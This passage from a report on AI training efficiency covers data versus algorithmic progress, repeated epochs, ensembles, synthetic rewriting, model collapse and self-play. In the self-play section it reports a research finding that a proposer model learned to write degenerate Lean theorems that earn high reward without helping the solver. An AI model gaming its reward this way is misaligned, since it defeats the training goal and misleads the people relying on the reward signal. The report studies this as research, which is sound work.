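Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a tenfold gain each year, it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from developers moving from raw web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Millidge also credits data for part of the success of reinforcement learning, because it had made pretrained models good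 enough to earn some reward from the start. But Millidge sees algorithmic change picking up, with new optimizers and changes to the Transformer at DeepSeek and Google.

Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute the high rates to scale. In the revised version of their study, they account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88 per cent of it (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and Chinchilla's proportions, both of which help more as compute grows. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, gains about 63 per cent a year measured against the LSTM and nothing measured against an ordinary Transformer.

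Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. They name better data as one possible reason for the gap, but they ran no experiments on datasets.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and a co-author, Han, ran such experiments and published the results in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, and one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. Each recipe included the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and so on. They then trained models using recipes from some years and datasets from others, with 10^17 to 10^19 operations of compute. At one amount of compute, they tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset.

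The researchers scored each model on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They could not compare models by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. They used the same tokenizer throughout, and for every combination they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. This let them estimate how much compute the 2019 version needed to match a newer one.

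At 10^19 operations, six years of better datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements seemed largely independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores across combinations of recipe and dataset. However, moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 pair cut compute by a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year), which is less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

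Patel and Han acknowledge that their largest run used about one 59,000th of Chinchilla's compute. A small model can store little of what it reads, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some changes to the training recipe also help only in big runs, and many of the most important ones were meant to keep a run stable across many thousands of chips or let it fit in memory, rather than to save compute. Large runs would fail without these changes, but an experiment at 10^19 operations does not measure that benefit.

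The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The models trained on the Pile probably learned things that English multiple-choice questions do not measure. Patel and Han also warn that the results depend on which recipe and dataset represent each year, and that they could not tune every setting.

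This result is in some tension with the literature that Gundlach and colleagues cite, in which most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Both results may be right, because the studies differ in scale and in the datasets they compare. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence that data selection mattered a great deal for small models, but weak evidence about the proportions at the frontier.

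### When better data looks like less data

OpenWebText was large enough for all of Patel and Han's runs. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion. The twelvefold saving came from the choice of tokens, not from the model learning more from each one.

Developers can now reach a given score with a smaller training set, but they need more raw text to build it. By the square-root rule, a twelvefold saving in compute means about 3.5 times less training text for the same score. However, the curators of the newer datasets started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. A developer that keeps the best tenth of what it collects must gather ten trillion tokens to train on one trillion.

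Distillation can hide data in the same way. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model called BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. Its developers trained it on BERT's outputs, and the usual accounting leaves out the data used to train BERT itself.

The difference matters less to newcomers if somebody publishes the filtered dataset. UltraFineWeb is public, so anyone can use the selected text without having to scrape the web. But if a laboratory keeps its filters and data mixture secret, its advantage shifts from owning text to knowing which text to use. That knowledge is expensive to acquire because testing a mixture means training models on it.

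Selection also has limits. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills and knowledge it contains. Filtering improves quality, but it cannot add instructions for running a factory machine to a collection that has none. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are subsets of Common Crawl, and they describe this kind of progress as using up a finite stock. Forethought expects quality to become harder to improve once it reaches the level of the best human experts, because developers will then have to create better examples instead of finding them.

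### The comparison with people

AI models still appear to need far more data than people do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that figure fits only the top of the range. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which trained on 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000.

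The obvious objection is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. It is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found a good way of learning, and each person still learns from scratch. Patel adds that an educated adult does not need a hundred teachers to pick up another programming language, whereas a model needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill even after pretraining. This second reply is stronger because it compares learners that have both already had a general education.

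Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that counting sensory input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap with a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. In reply, Patel points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a mind could do without all of them, since a blind person still handles objects and gets physical feedback from moving around.

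Some researchers expect larger models to close the gap with humans in data efficiency, since larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. But by the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need between a tenth and a seventh of the text to reach the same loss, so size cannot close a thousands-fold gap.

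Another weakness of the comparison is that models learn a wider range of things than any one person. Someone who has taken in 200 million tokens does not write in dozens of languages or know the case law of several countries, so part of the difference in data reflects a difference in breadth. But the gap is also large for driving, which is a narrow skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla use a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even counting all 16 years of earlier experience. By this standard, machines remain very inefficient learners despite any improvement since 2019.

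### What a clean measurement would need

To find out whether methods are getting more out of each token, a researcher would have to train models with the methods of successive years, using the same pool of text and the same target score, and give each method as much compute as it can use. The researcher would then record the smallest number of distinct tokens each method needs to reach the target. This would have to be done at several levels of difficulty, because a method that helps with an easy target may do nothing for a hard one. Patel and Han fixed the compute and let the amount of text vary, so they measured a different kind of efficiency. Experiments on deliberately small datasets come closer to this test, though at small scale.

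A count of the data used would also have to include what the training set leaves out: the pages that a filter discarded, the text used to train any teacher model, and the paid work of experts. Developers rarely publish enough detail for this. Moonshot AI, for example, reports a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency for Kimi K3 and credits the architecture, training methods and data together, according to Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The target score also needs checking, because a model that has already seen the test questions will seem to learn from very little data. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined disclosed enough about overlap between training text and tests to meet their criterion.

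If the smallest sufficient dataset kept shrinking while researchers drew from the same pool of text, better methods would be reducing the need for data, and this could continue after the web had no new text to offer. If it shrank only when researchers switched to a better-chosen pool, the gains would end once they could find no better text.

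## Getting more from a fixed stock of text with repetition and machine-written data

Several research groups have trained models on a small, fixed pool of text using far more computing power than a developer normally would. They matched the loss of an ordinary model with between a thirteenth and a half of the text. Some used bigger models or repeated passes over the same text, while others used groups of models or text that a model had rewritten.

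### The most that a bigger model can save

Making the model bigger is the simplest way to do with less text, and the Chinchilla formula puts a ceiling on it. Take a developer that has split its computing budget in the best possible way between parameters (N) and tokens (D). At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. Since compute is 6ND, this means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

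The penalty for limited size is therefore β/α times the penalty for limited text, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can grow until it equals that total. If D′ is the smaller amount of text at which this happens, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the corrected constants, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the ceiling is 7.1. It depends heavily on the exponents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and got α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which give 8.5. If both exponents were 0.3, the ceiling would be 10. D does not appear on the right-hand side, so the ceiling is the same for small and large developers.

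Approaching the ceiling requires much larger models and far more compute. With the corrected constants, cutting the text needed by a factor of four takes a model 17 times as large and 4.3 times the compute. A factor of five takes 12 times the compute, and a factor of six takes 76 times the compute and a model about 450 times as large. In practice, increasing model size alone can cut the text needed by a factor of perhaps four or five.

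This ceiling applies to one training recipe, in which the model trains on each token once and the settings suit plentiful text. A different recipe has different constants, and the minimum amount of text it needs may be lower.

### Reading the same text again

A developer can also go through its text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for what the repeats are worth. If U is the number of distinct tokens and k is the number of extra passes, then

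effective data = U × (1 + k* × (1 − e^(−k/k*))),

where k* is a constant estimated from experiments. The first repeats count for almost as much as fresh text. Later ones count for less and less, and the total never exceeds U × (1 + k*).

Under this formula, more passes can never do harm. In real training they eventually do, because the model starts to memorise the accidents of its training text instead of patterns that hold in new text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty for it. Their simplest version is

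L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + k))^β + P × k × N/U.

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but each extra pass also increases the last term, and the increase is larger when the model is large and the text is scarce. The constant P measures how badly a given recipe overfits.

The penalty changes how a developer should spend its compute. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, Chinchilla's formula favours a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs. The fullest version of the new formula favours 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.)

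Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly by working out how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each run with repeated text. In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is about five and a half epochs.

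They also found that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed body of text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Too much repetition can make a model worse. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

Qin and colleagues agree with Chai and Xiong that large models gain less from repetition, but they find that training on more tokens per parameter makes repeats less valuable, while Chai and Xiong find that it makes them more valuable. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeats from a fitted curve, and where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the implied amount of text. This explanation is plausible, since the trend in Chai and Xiong's own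 data disappears when they analyse it using Qin and colleagues' method.

The effect of model size matters more here, because the biggest models are the ones that run short of text. The formula that Qin and colleagues fitted implies that unlimited repetition could make a corpus as useful as one about five times its size for a model of 600 million parameters trained at Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. For a model as large as Chinchilla, the multiple falls to about 1.6. That figure extrapolates more than a hundredfold in model size, so its exact value means little, but it is a reason to doubt that savings measured on small models carry over to large ones.

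### Heavier regularisation and groups of models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get if text is limited but compute is unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text and first tuned the standard training recipe, trying different model sizes and numbers of epochs. A model with 600 million parameters got the lowest loss, 3.75. One with 1.4 billion did worse because it overfitted.

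Kim and colleagues first changed weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if the text repeatedly pushes it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise chance details. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, worked best for their larger models. With that setting, bigger models were always better, and the loss fell along a smooth curve towards 3.43. Similarly, Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

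The second change was to train several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and average their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit that Kim and colleagues had estimated for a single model of infinite size. They cite earlier theoretical work for a possible reason. Often several clues in a text predict the next word, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while models trained separately tend to learn different ones.

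| Recipe (200 million tokens) | Estimated best loss | Saving in text, estimated limit | Saving in text, largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Heavy weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The often-quoted saving of 5.17 is for an infinite number of infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues got it by fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves, and they advise treating such limits as rough estimates. The saving of 3.75 is firmer because it comes from an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that they trained.

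Either figure is in addition to much of what can be saved through model size and repetition. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters. The baseline had 600 million, 60 times as many, and had already been trained on the text several times. Kim and colleagues also found that the saving held at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from their curves that it will persist beyond that. But Chinchilla was trained on almost 900 times as much text as their largest test, and the curve from Qin and colleagues suggests that the saving will not persist.

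An ensemble is inefficient to run because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the model trained only on the original text.

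Kim and colleagues report their largest reduction in data use, 17.5-fold, in mathematics. They further trained Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's pretrained open-weight model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on the whole collection averaged 39.2 per cent.

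Part of the saving comes from better tuning. The run on 73 billion tokens mostly used another team's settings, including large batches (a batch is the set of examples processed before each adjustment of the parameters). On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. Better tuning would probably have raised the score on the whole collection too, making the saving smaller.

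Even so, the result is important for anyone with a small specialised dataset, because it took so little compute. An ensemble of four models scored 40.4 per cent. Each model trained on the 4 billion tokens four times, so together they processed 64 billion tokens, fewer than the 73 billion in the run they beat. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of the four models into a single model, the score rose to 41.0 per cent, and running it no longer took the extra compute an ensemble needs. So a developer that starts from somebody else's general model may be able to use much less specialised text without using more compute.

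### The Slowrun benchmark and q0

Q Labs, a research company, runs a public contest called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on time or compute, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Q Labs converts the loss into a data saving by looking up how much text ordinary reference models need to match it. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by March an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched the loss that the reference models reach with 1 billion tokens, a tenfold saving.

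In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised this to 12.9-fold. They use an ensemble too, but they build it differently:

- They save many models from one long run instead of training each from scratch. The run is divided into cycles of two epochs. At the start of a cycle the adjustments to the parameters are large, which moves the model away from its previous solution. The adjustments then shrink so that the model settles, and the program saves a copy.
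- After the first eight cycles, each new copy trains partly on the real text and partly on the predictions of the copy before it. Those predictions also carry information about which wrong answers were nearly right.
- A small program uses about 132,000 tokens of unseen text to decide how much weight each copy gets. It often favours copies that are mediocre on their own but make different mistakes from the rest.

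The largest version has 1.8 billion parameters per model and uses five parallel runs of 96 cycles each, for a total of 960 epochs. It reached a loss of 2.987, which the reference models need about 1.29 billion tokens to match.

The reference models are easy to beat, however. Mandal and colleagues also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter model normally for four epochs, without an ensemble, and got a loss of 3.365. The reference models need 400 million tokens to reach that loss. A large model and four ordinary passes are therefore enough for a fourfold saving by this measure. The remaining factor of about three took 240 times as many epochs, and going from 256 epochs to 960 raised the saving only from 12.0 to 12.9. The 12.9 is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the baseline in Kim's study already used large models and repetition.

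### Having a model rewrite the text

A developer can have one model write new versions of a page instead of training another model on the same page ten times. The rewriting model receives a human-written document and an instruction, for example to turn it into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The developer then trains the other model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Rewriting is now a common way to produce synthetic data for pretraining.

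Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, worked out how much rewriting is worth paying for. Let R be the share of the training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r the number of parameters in the rewriting model. The total cost is then

C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D.

The first part is the usual training compute. The second has a factor of 4 because the rewriting model uses about two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version.

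The rewriting model in their main experiments was SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rewriting a token takes more than five times as much compute as training a 200-million-parameter model on it, but only about 5 per cent as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. This helps explain their main result, which is that when human text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent for runs of 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22. The 32 per cent figure came from a curve fitted to much smaller runs, so they tested it by training four 22-billion-parameter models with different shares of rewrites. The model with 32 per cent did best, and its loss was within 1.1 per cent of the forecast.

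This model did better than SmolLM2 on unseen text from 10 of 16 sources, despite using less than a tenth of the compute that went into SmolLM2. A model can therefore surpass the one that rewrote its training text on some sources, although SmolLM2 kept a small lead on average. Rewriting explains only part of the result, because a model of the same size trained without any rewrites had already beaten SmolLM2 on six of those ten sources. Rewriting made the difference on the other four.

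The gains were largest in subjects where SmolLM2 had better training material than the target model. Its developers had trained it on special collections of mathematics and computer code, while the human text in this experiment was educational web pages. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100 per cent. About a third of the average improvement over training on human text alone came from a single collection of computer code. In these cases the rewrites mostly passed on knowledge from SmolLM2's 11 trillion tokens of training text.

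To find out whether rewriting helps without such outside knowledge, Roberts and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a fixed pool of 5 billion tokens. They pretrained the rewriting model on that pool alone and made it the same size as the target model. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit after about three epochs, while those trained on a mixture of human text and rewrites kept improving for longer and reached a lower loss at every size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. As the training budget for the largest model grew from the equivalent of 3 epochs to 24, the share of rewrites in the best mixture rose from 13 to 71 per cent. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but for question answering the human text alone was better up to the equivalent of six epochs.

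This is the best evidence that rewriting can stretch a fixed stock of text, though the experiment relied partly on another model. A freshly pretrained model doesn't follow instructions, so Roberts and colleagues trained the rewriting model further on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Those documents came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14 per cent of the pool, which is too few to pass on much knowledge but was enough to teach the model to rewrite. Their compute totals also leave out pretraining the rewriting model, which takes as much compute as one epoch of the target model's training. Including it would add a third to their smallest compute budget and about 4 per cent to their largest.

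Rewriting is less certain to help the largest models. Qin and colleagues also used SmolLM2, and their formula implies that when text is plentiful, paraphrases become useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more. The 22-billion-parameter model seems to contradict this, because it did clearly better with rewrites, but much of its gain came from knowledge that its own web pages lacked. When Roberts and colleagues started from another collection of web text, rewriting still helped, but by less. A leading developer that already has good collections of code and mathematics may gain even less.

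### Model collapse

An obvious objection to machine-written data is that models trained on it should get worse, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024 and called model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears once in every million tokens of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million tokens. The fact has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in them. If it is missing, a second model trained only on that text cannot learn it, and neither can any model trained on the second one's output. Over many generations the text becomes less varied and its errors build up.

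The objection applies when synthetic text replaces human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic text to the human text. Kim and colleagues considered the evidence in that paper limited, but their own test supports the conclusion. They had a 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 write new text, then trained two fresh models of the same size on equal numbers of tokens. The model trained only on the new text did much worse, with a loss of 4.07. The model trained on equal parts of the new and original text reached 3.44, better than the 3.57 they got from the original text alone.

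That test covers only one generation. The chain of models in q0 is longer, since all but the first few of the 64 successive copies in a run learned from the copy before. Real text still had slightly more than half the weight in every cycle, and there was no sign of collapse. When Mandal and colleagues removed the step of learning from the previous copy, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, which lowers the data saving from about 12-fold to 11-fold. Rewriting should be safer than free generation because every rewrite starts from a human document.

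Model collapse remains a risk for developers that cannot tell human text from machine text. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023, to limit the amount of text written by language models. Newcomers can do the same because the older web archives are public, but recent human writing is harder to separate from machine text.

Keeping the human text prevents decline, but it does not add knowledge. A model trained on a fixed pool of text can rephrase that text, which helps the next model learn its content more thoroughly, but it cannot supply measurements, events or techniques missing from the pool. To get those, a developer needs new data, a way to test ideas against the world, or a model that has learned from a different pool.

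### What the savings cost in computing power

None of these papers reports in a comparable form how much compute its data saving requires, but the 6ND rule can give a rough estimate for the five-model ensemble from Kim and colleagues and for the largest version of q0.

Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles implies about 16 passes over the 200 million tokens for each of the five models. Training all five would then take 5 × 6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16, or about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. The alternative was to find 3.75 times as much text and train a 600-million-parameter model on it in the standard way, which would have taken about 1.1 × 10^19 operations with four passes. The ensemble needed roughly 12 times as much compute.

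For q0, the rule gives 6 × 1.8 billion × 100 million × 960, or about 1.0 × 10^21 operations. This is too low because the model runs its data through ten of its 30 layers five times, which takes as much work as running a model with 70 layers. Each new copy also requires computing the previous copy's predictions. Including both brings the total to about 3 × 10^21 operations. A single pass of a model with 1.8 billion parameters over 1.29 billion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations.

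| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Saving in text | Training compute (operations) | Compute relative to an ordinary run with more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 3.75-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | about 12 times |
| q0, largest version | 100 million | 12.9-fold | 1.0 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21 | about 75 to 230 times |

Distillation into a single model reduces the compute needed to run the result, but not the compute needed to train it. Training the distilled 300-million-parameter model took about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, including those used to train the eight models that generated its training text, or about 27 times as many as the best ordinary model of its size trained on the same original text.

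At these multiples, most developers would not have enough compute to reduce their data needs by much. If q0's trade-off between compute and data still held at that scale, matching Chinchilla with a thirteenth of its text, about 110 billion tokens, would take between 4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The upper figure is more than a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer with that much compute could train a far better model on public text. Only a developer that had run out of suitable text would choose this approach, and newcomers are years away from running out.

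Nobody has published a test near that scale. The largest run in these studies, the 22-billion-parameter model, used 10^22 operations, about a ten-thousandth of a leading run, and it had plenty of human text. The experiments that did limit the amount of text used pools of 100 million to 5 billion tokens and models of at most 3 billion parameters. The exception was the mathematics test, which started from a model that Meta had trained on much more text. At these sizes, small changes in the training recipe strongly affect loss, and most of the evaluations are simple multiple-choice questions.

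Rewriting takes much less compute than ensembles. It requires a model that can already write well, but that model need not be a leading one. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of a bigger rewriting model levelled off at around 3 billion parameters. Rewriting 10 trillion tokens with a model of that size would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Suitable models are free to download, and as long as other developers keep publishing them, a newcomer can benefit from the trillions of tokens used to train them without collecting any of that text.

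## Self-play and other training without human examples

A model can gain knowledge that a fixed pool of text lacks by trying things out and checking the results, but not by rewriting the text. Self-play is training in which a model improves by competing against itself or by working on problems it sets itself. It needs no human examples of good answers, but it does need a very large number of attempts, which require computing power, and a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. How much the model improves depends mostly on how good the verifier is.

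### Board games

Board games are nearly ideal for self-play. Their rules are exact, so a computer can simulate a game for little more than the price of electricity, and every game ends with a clear result. The opponent is always at the right level because it is the same program.

DeepMind's first versions of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began by learning to imitate human players, while AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it learned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its model took in a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the model to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually led it to a better move than the model's first choice. After the game, training adjusted the model to bring its probabilities closer to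 the search results and its estimate closer to the game's actual outcome. The improved model then made the next search stronger.

The search takes the place of human teaching and requires only computing power. The finished model had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searched before moving. Even a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins 75 per cent of the time.

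After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version played 29 million games over 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had used human data, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a model of the same design on expert human moves. That model was stronger at first and better at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of self-play on DeepMind's computers.

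Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, training a separate copy for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
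| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

DeepMind generated AlphaZero's self-play games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, and trained the models on another 64 newer ones. For Go, this took 34 hours, so generating the games used 170,000 chip-hours, or about 19 years on a single chip. A hardware chart in DeepMind's public announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, shows only the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero played on, not the chips used to train it. Training AlphaZero took a data centre, but anyone with a copy of the finished program could have run it on one machine.

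People did give AlphaZero a perfect simulator of each game that determined which moves were legal, when a game was over and who had won. A competent programmer can write such a simulator for chess fairly quickly, but nobody can write one for running a company or developing a drug, a limit Hwang pointed out in 2018.

### How a language model sets its own problems

Most useful work with language is not a contest, so researchers have models write problems for themselves instead. One round usually goes like this:

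1. A proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A solver attempts each problem several times.
3. A verifier scores the attempts.
4. Training updates both roles. The solver becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well, and the proposer becomes more likely to write problems of a useful difficulty.

Both roles normally start as copies of the same pretrained model, and some systems use a single model with two different prompts.

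A problem is most useful for training when the solver succeeds only some of the time. Many training methods compare the score of each attempt with the average score on the same problem. If the solver gets a share s of its attempts right, the variance of the scores is s × (1 − s), which is largest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. When the variance is zero, every score equals the average, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

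Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, started without human-written problems. They differ mainly in how they check answers (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026, *J-Zero*). In Absolute Zero, the model sets itself programming tasks and a computer runs the code to check the answers. In R-Zero, a solver model answers each question many times and the system treats the most common answer as correct. This works only if the solver is usually right. If it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, training reinforces the mistake.

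R-Zero improves mathematics in models that are already fairly good at it. When Chu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, the average over seven mathematics tests rose from 45.4 to 51.2. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on a competition-level test, from 7.2 to 13.3 per cent, but the model became worse at following instructions. Chu and colleagues found that the same model mostly got better at following instructions, so the side effects are uncertain. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-Zero lowered all seven scores that Huang and colleagues measured. That model could initially solve hardly any of the competition problems, so majority votes probably rewarded many wrong answers.

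### Why self-play stalls

Systems like these often stop improving after a few rounds. In Chu and colleagues' tests, R-Zero peaked in its second round. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. Over three rounds, the smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

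*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the plateau to the proposer. Most systems reward the proposer only according to how often the solver succeeds, and over a long run it learns to write problems that earn a high reward but don't help the solver improve. Bailey and colleagues observed this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Late in training, more than 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems, and the conclusions had grown to nearly ten times the usual length.

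Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, shows the proposer a problem that the solver has not yet solved and asks for an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, then grades the new problem:

grade = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it does not. The grade cannot fall below zero, and a theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets zero. The proposer's reward is the grade multiplied by 1 − s, where s is again the share of successful attempts. The reward is zero if the solver never solves the problem, or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. A theorem with the top grade of 8 that the solver proves in one of eight attempts earns the highest possible reward, 8 × 7/8 = 7.

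Bailey and colleagues ran this for 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean problems, starting from the open-weight model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than its 671-billion-parameter version solved with four attempts at each.

That comparison favours the small model, because its total includes every problem it solved at any point in training. It also produced about 470 times as many outputs as the large model, which made 13,292 attempts. The experiment shows that a small model can find many more proofs by training on a fixed set of problems, but not that it would do better than the large model if both had four attempts at a new set.

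A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the original problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that self-play would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems, 7 per cent more than reinforcement learning would. Reinforcement learning left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million outputs, and self-play solved almost a tenth of these within 8 million. Self-play would still leave a third of the problems unsolved at its estimated limit, though some may be impossible to prove because of errors in translating them into Lean.

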